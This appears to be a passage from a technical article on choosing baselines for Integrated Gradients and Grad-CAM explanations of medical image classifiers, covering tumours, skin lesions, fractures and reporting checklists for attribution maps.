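A tumour that takes up contrast agent is brighter than normal brain, so it differs from a black baseline in the same direction as it differs from normal tissue, and its difference factor is large. A black baseline also assigns no attribution to the black air around the head. There is direct evidence that black can be adequate here, since it had the best mask overlap of the generator-free baselines that Geiger and colleagues tested.

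This result conflicts with the advice of Sarpong and Commey, who call a zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs" and recommend a blurred or average image. Their rule is a sensible warning for dark findings but too general. Blurring hardly changes the inside of a large tumour, so a blurred baseline lacks much of the contrast with the original image that IG needs. Generated healthy versions of the image did better than a black baseline and are worth using if a good generator is available.

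The black baseline still has weaknesses. A tumour's dead centre and the swelling around it can both be dark, so they would get little credit or the wrong sign. Healthy blood vessels also take up the agent, so even a small gradient there can produce a visible score. If the software normalises each scan by its own average, an array of zeros is no longer black, and the evidence above doesn't apply to it.

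### A dark skin lesion

The right comparison for a melanoma depends on the model's classes. The network of Margeloiu and colleagues separates melanoma from two kinds of harmless growth and has no class for bare skin, so the attribution should explain why the network chose melanoma over a harmless growth. EG with photographs of harmless growths as baselines suits this comparison. Brown shades common to both groups then rightly get little attribution, leaving the features that distinguish the melanoma.

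For a network that distinguishes lesions from normal skin, a reasonable baseline is a uniform image in the patient's own skin colour, taken as the median of the skin around the lesion. A fixed light colour would be unfair to patients with darker skin, because their normal skin would also differ from the baseline. Suppose a lesion has a red value of 0.2 and the surrounding skin 0.4. With a baseline of 0.8, the differences are 0.6 for the lesion and 0.4 for the skin, so normal skin can receive two thirds as much attribution as the lesion. With the patient's own skin colour as the baseline, the differences are 0.2 for the lesion and 0 for the skin.

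A baseline of uniform skin colour can reveal that the network relies on hairs, ink marks or rulers, because these differ from the baseline and can show up in the map. If the baseline is instead the original photograph with only the lesion filled in by software, these features are identical in both images and score zero, even if the network relies on them.

Both suggestions are inferences, since Margeloiu and colleagues tested only random-noise baselines. Pale, scar-like areas inside a melanoma could match the baseline's skin colour and lose attribution. A network's output for a picture of plain skin may also be unpredictable, so it is especially important to run the network on this baseline.

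### If no healthy-image generator exists

The next table compares Geiger and colleagues' best results with and without a generator. Each cell gives the PR-AUC, followed by the share of attribution outside the mask.

| Finding | Best PR-AUC without a generator | Best PR-AUC with a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Manometry disorders | EG over healthy images: 0.24, 82% | 0.32, 72% |
| Pneumothorax | White: 0.15, 90% | 0.15, 85% |
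| Brain tumour | Black: 0.39, 65% | 0.46, 62% |

Doing without a generator worsens results most for manometry and only a little for pneumothorax, where the generated images were poor anyway. A blurred copy of the image did about as well as a white baseline on pneumothorax and is another option when the pneumothorax is small. No simple baseline is best for all three findings, so no software library's default can be right for every diagnosis.

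These results and the formula suggest a few rules. For a thin line, the baseline can be the same image with the line filled in or blurred. For a finding brighter than everything around it, a black baseline may be enough. An average of healthy scans is reasonable when the scans line up closely. When they don't, EG over healthy images is an option, although the map will then also reflect ordinary differences between patients. If none of these fits, separate maps from black and white baselines at least show which scores depend on the choice of baseline.

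Geiger and colleagues suggest combining generated and conventional baselines in future work to make explanations more robust. A finding that receives attribution with several baselines is better supported than one that receives it with only one, though a bias in the network can affect the results with every baseline.

### When to use a method without a baseline

A method without a baseline is better when no image represents the alternative well, when a finding mixes dark and bright parts, or when a reader only needs to know roughly where to look. Plain gradients keep fine detail but measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel rather than how much each pixel contributes to it, while Grad-CAM produces coarser maps.

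*MSK-LLaVA*, from November 2026, gives readers Grad-CAM heatmaps and an automatically written report. In a test with 116 examinations, three doctors who weren't radiologists detected 76.6% of the fractures without help and 94.3% with the heatmaps and reports. Their overall accuracy rose from 88.2% to 94.3%. The study didn't test the heatmaps separately from the reports, so we don't know how much the heatmaps contributed.

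The system computes each heatmap at the final block of a ConvNeXt-Large network, from an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. These networks normally shrink each side by a factor of 32 by that block, leaving a grid of 32 by 32 cells. If the X-ray covers 25 cm, each cell is about 8 mm wide. A fracture line half a millimetre wide takes up a small part of a cell, so the heatmap can point a doctor to the right part of the bone but can't show whether the network used the dark line or the bone beside it. Enlarging the heatmap to fit the X-ray makes it look smoother but adds no detail.

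Two other design choices limit what the heatmaps can explain. First, the heatmaps come from an earlier fracture classifier that the developers used as a starting point for the final system. A different model writes the report, so the heatmap and the text can disagree. Second, the software hides the heatmap when the classifier's fracture probability is below 0.50. This spares readers a distracting map on most normal X-rays, but it also leaves them without a map when the classifier misses a fracture.

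### What to report

Two guides from 2026 ask authors to disclose the choices behind their maps. In July, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Several items bear directly on baselines:

- The exact output under explanation, such as a probability or a logit.
- Whether the map shows signed or absolute scores, and any clipping or smoothing.
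- The baseline, or the set of images from which the baselines come and how many the software drew.
- The path, the number of steps and the size of the integration error.
- Known failure modes that may apply to the study.

They also ask for measures of faithfulness and stability, and for a randomisation test, which checks whether the map changes when the network's weights or training labels are randomised. A black baseline can pass this test and still fail on a dark finding, because the rest of the map may change as expected while a black fracture's attribution stays at zero whatever the weights.

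Sarpong and Commey count a map's dependence on its baseline as a failure only if the researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the map as the only correct one. This is reasonable, but zero may be black, grey or white in a medical image, so authors who report a "zero baseline" should also state which shade it represents. Similarly, the checklist's IG example gives an insertion score of 0.74 without specifying the replacement image, which can change the ranking of maps.

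The August recommendations in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* concern tissue slides, but most of them apply to other images. They include reporting the baseline and number of steps for IG and the chosen layer for Grad-CAM, presenting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and describing where the methods disagree. The preferred perturbations are blurring, filling with neighbouring tissue or varying the stain colour, rather than using zeros or solid colours. The choice of perturbation affects the comparison between methods, since IG with a black baseline and occlusion with a black patch can agree simply because both ignore black pixels.

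Disclosure is largely voluntary for now. According to the pathology recommendations, the US and European approval systems for medical devices don't specify how much evidence about explanations is enough.

A fracture study could use the following wording. All its numbers are invented except the input values for black and white, which match the preprocessing in *MSK-LLaVA*:

> We explained the fracture logit with Integrated Gradients (straight path, 200 steps). The baseline was a blurred copy of each X-ray (standard deviation 20 pixels), used to represent bone without a fracture line. Black enters the network as −0.91 and white as 2.76. The median fracture probability was 0.93 on the X-rays and 0.05 on the baselines, and the scores summed to within 1% of the difference in logits. Of the marked fracture pixels, 6% nearly matched the baseline (within 5% of the brightness range) and 9% were brighter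 than it. The maps show signed scores without clipping, and the supplement contains maps made with black and with white baselines.

The first sentence and the summation error cover items requested in the two guides. The input values, the output on the baseline and the comparison of fracture pixels are additions inferred from how IG fails. They take little space and let a reader judge whether a fracture is blank in the attribution map because of the network or because of the baseline.
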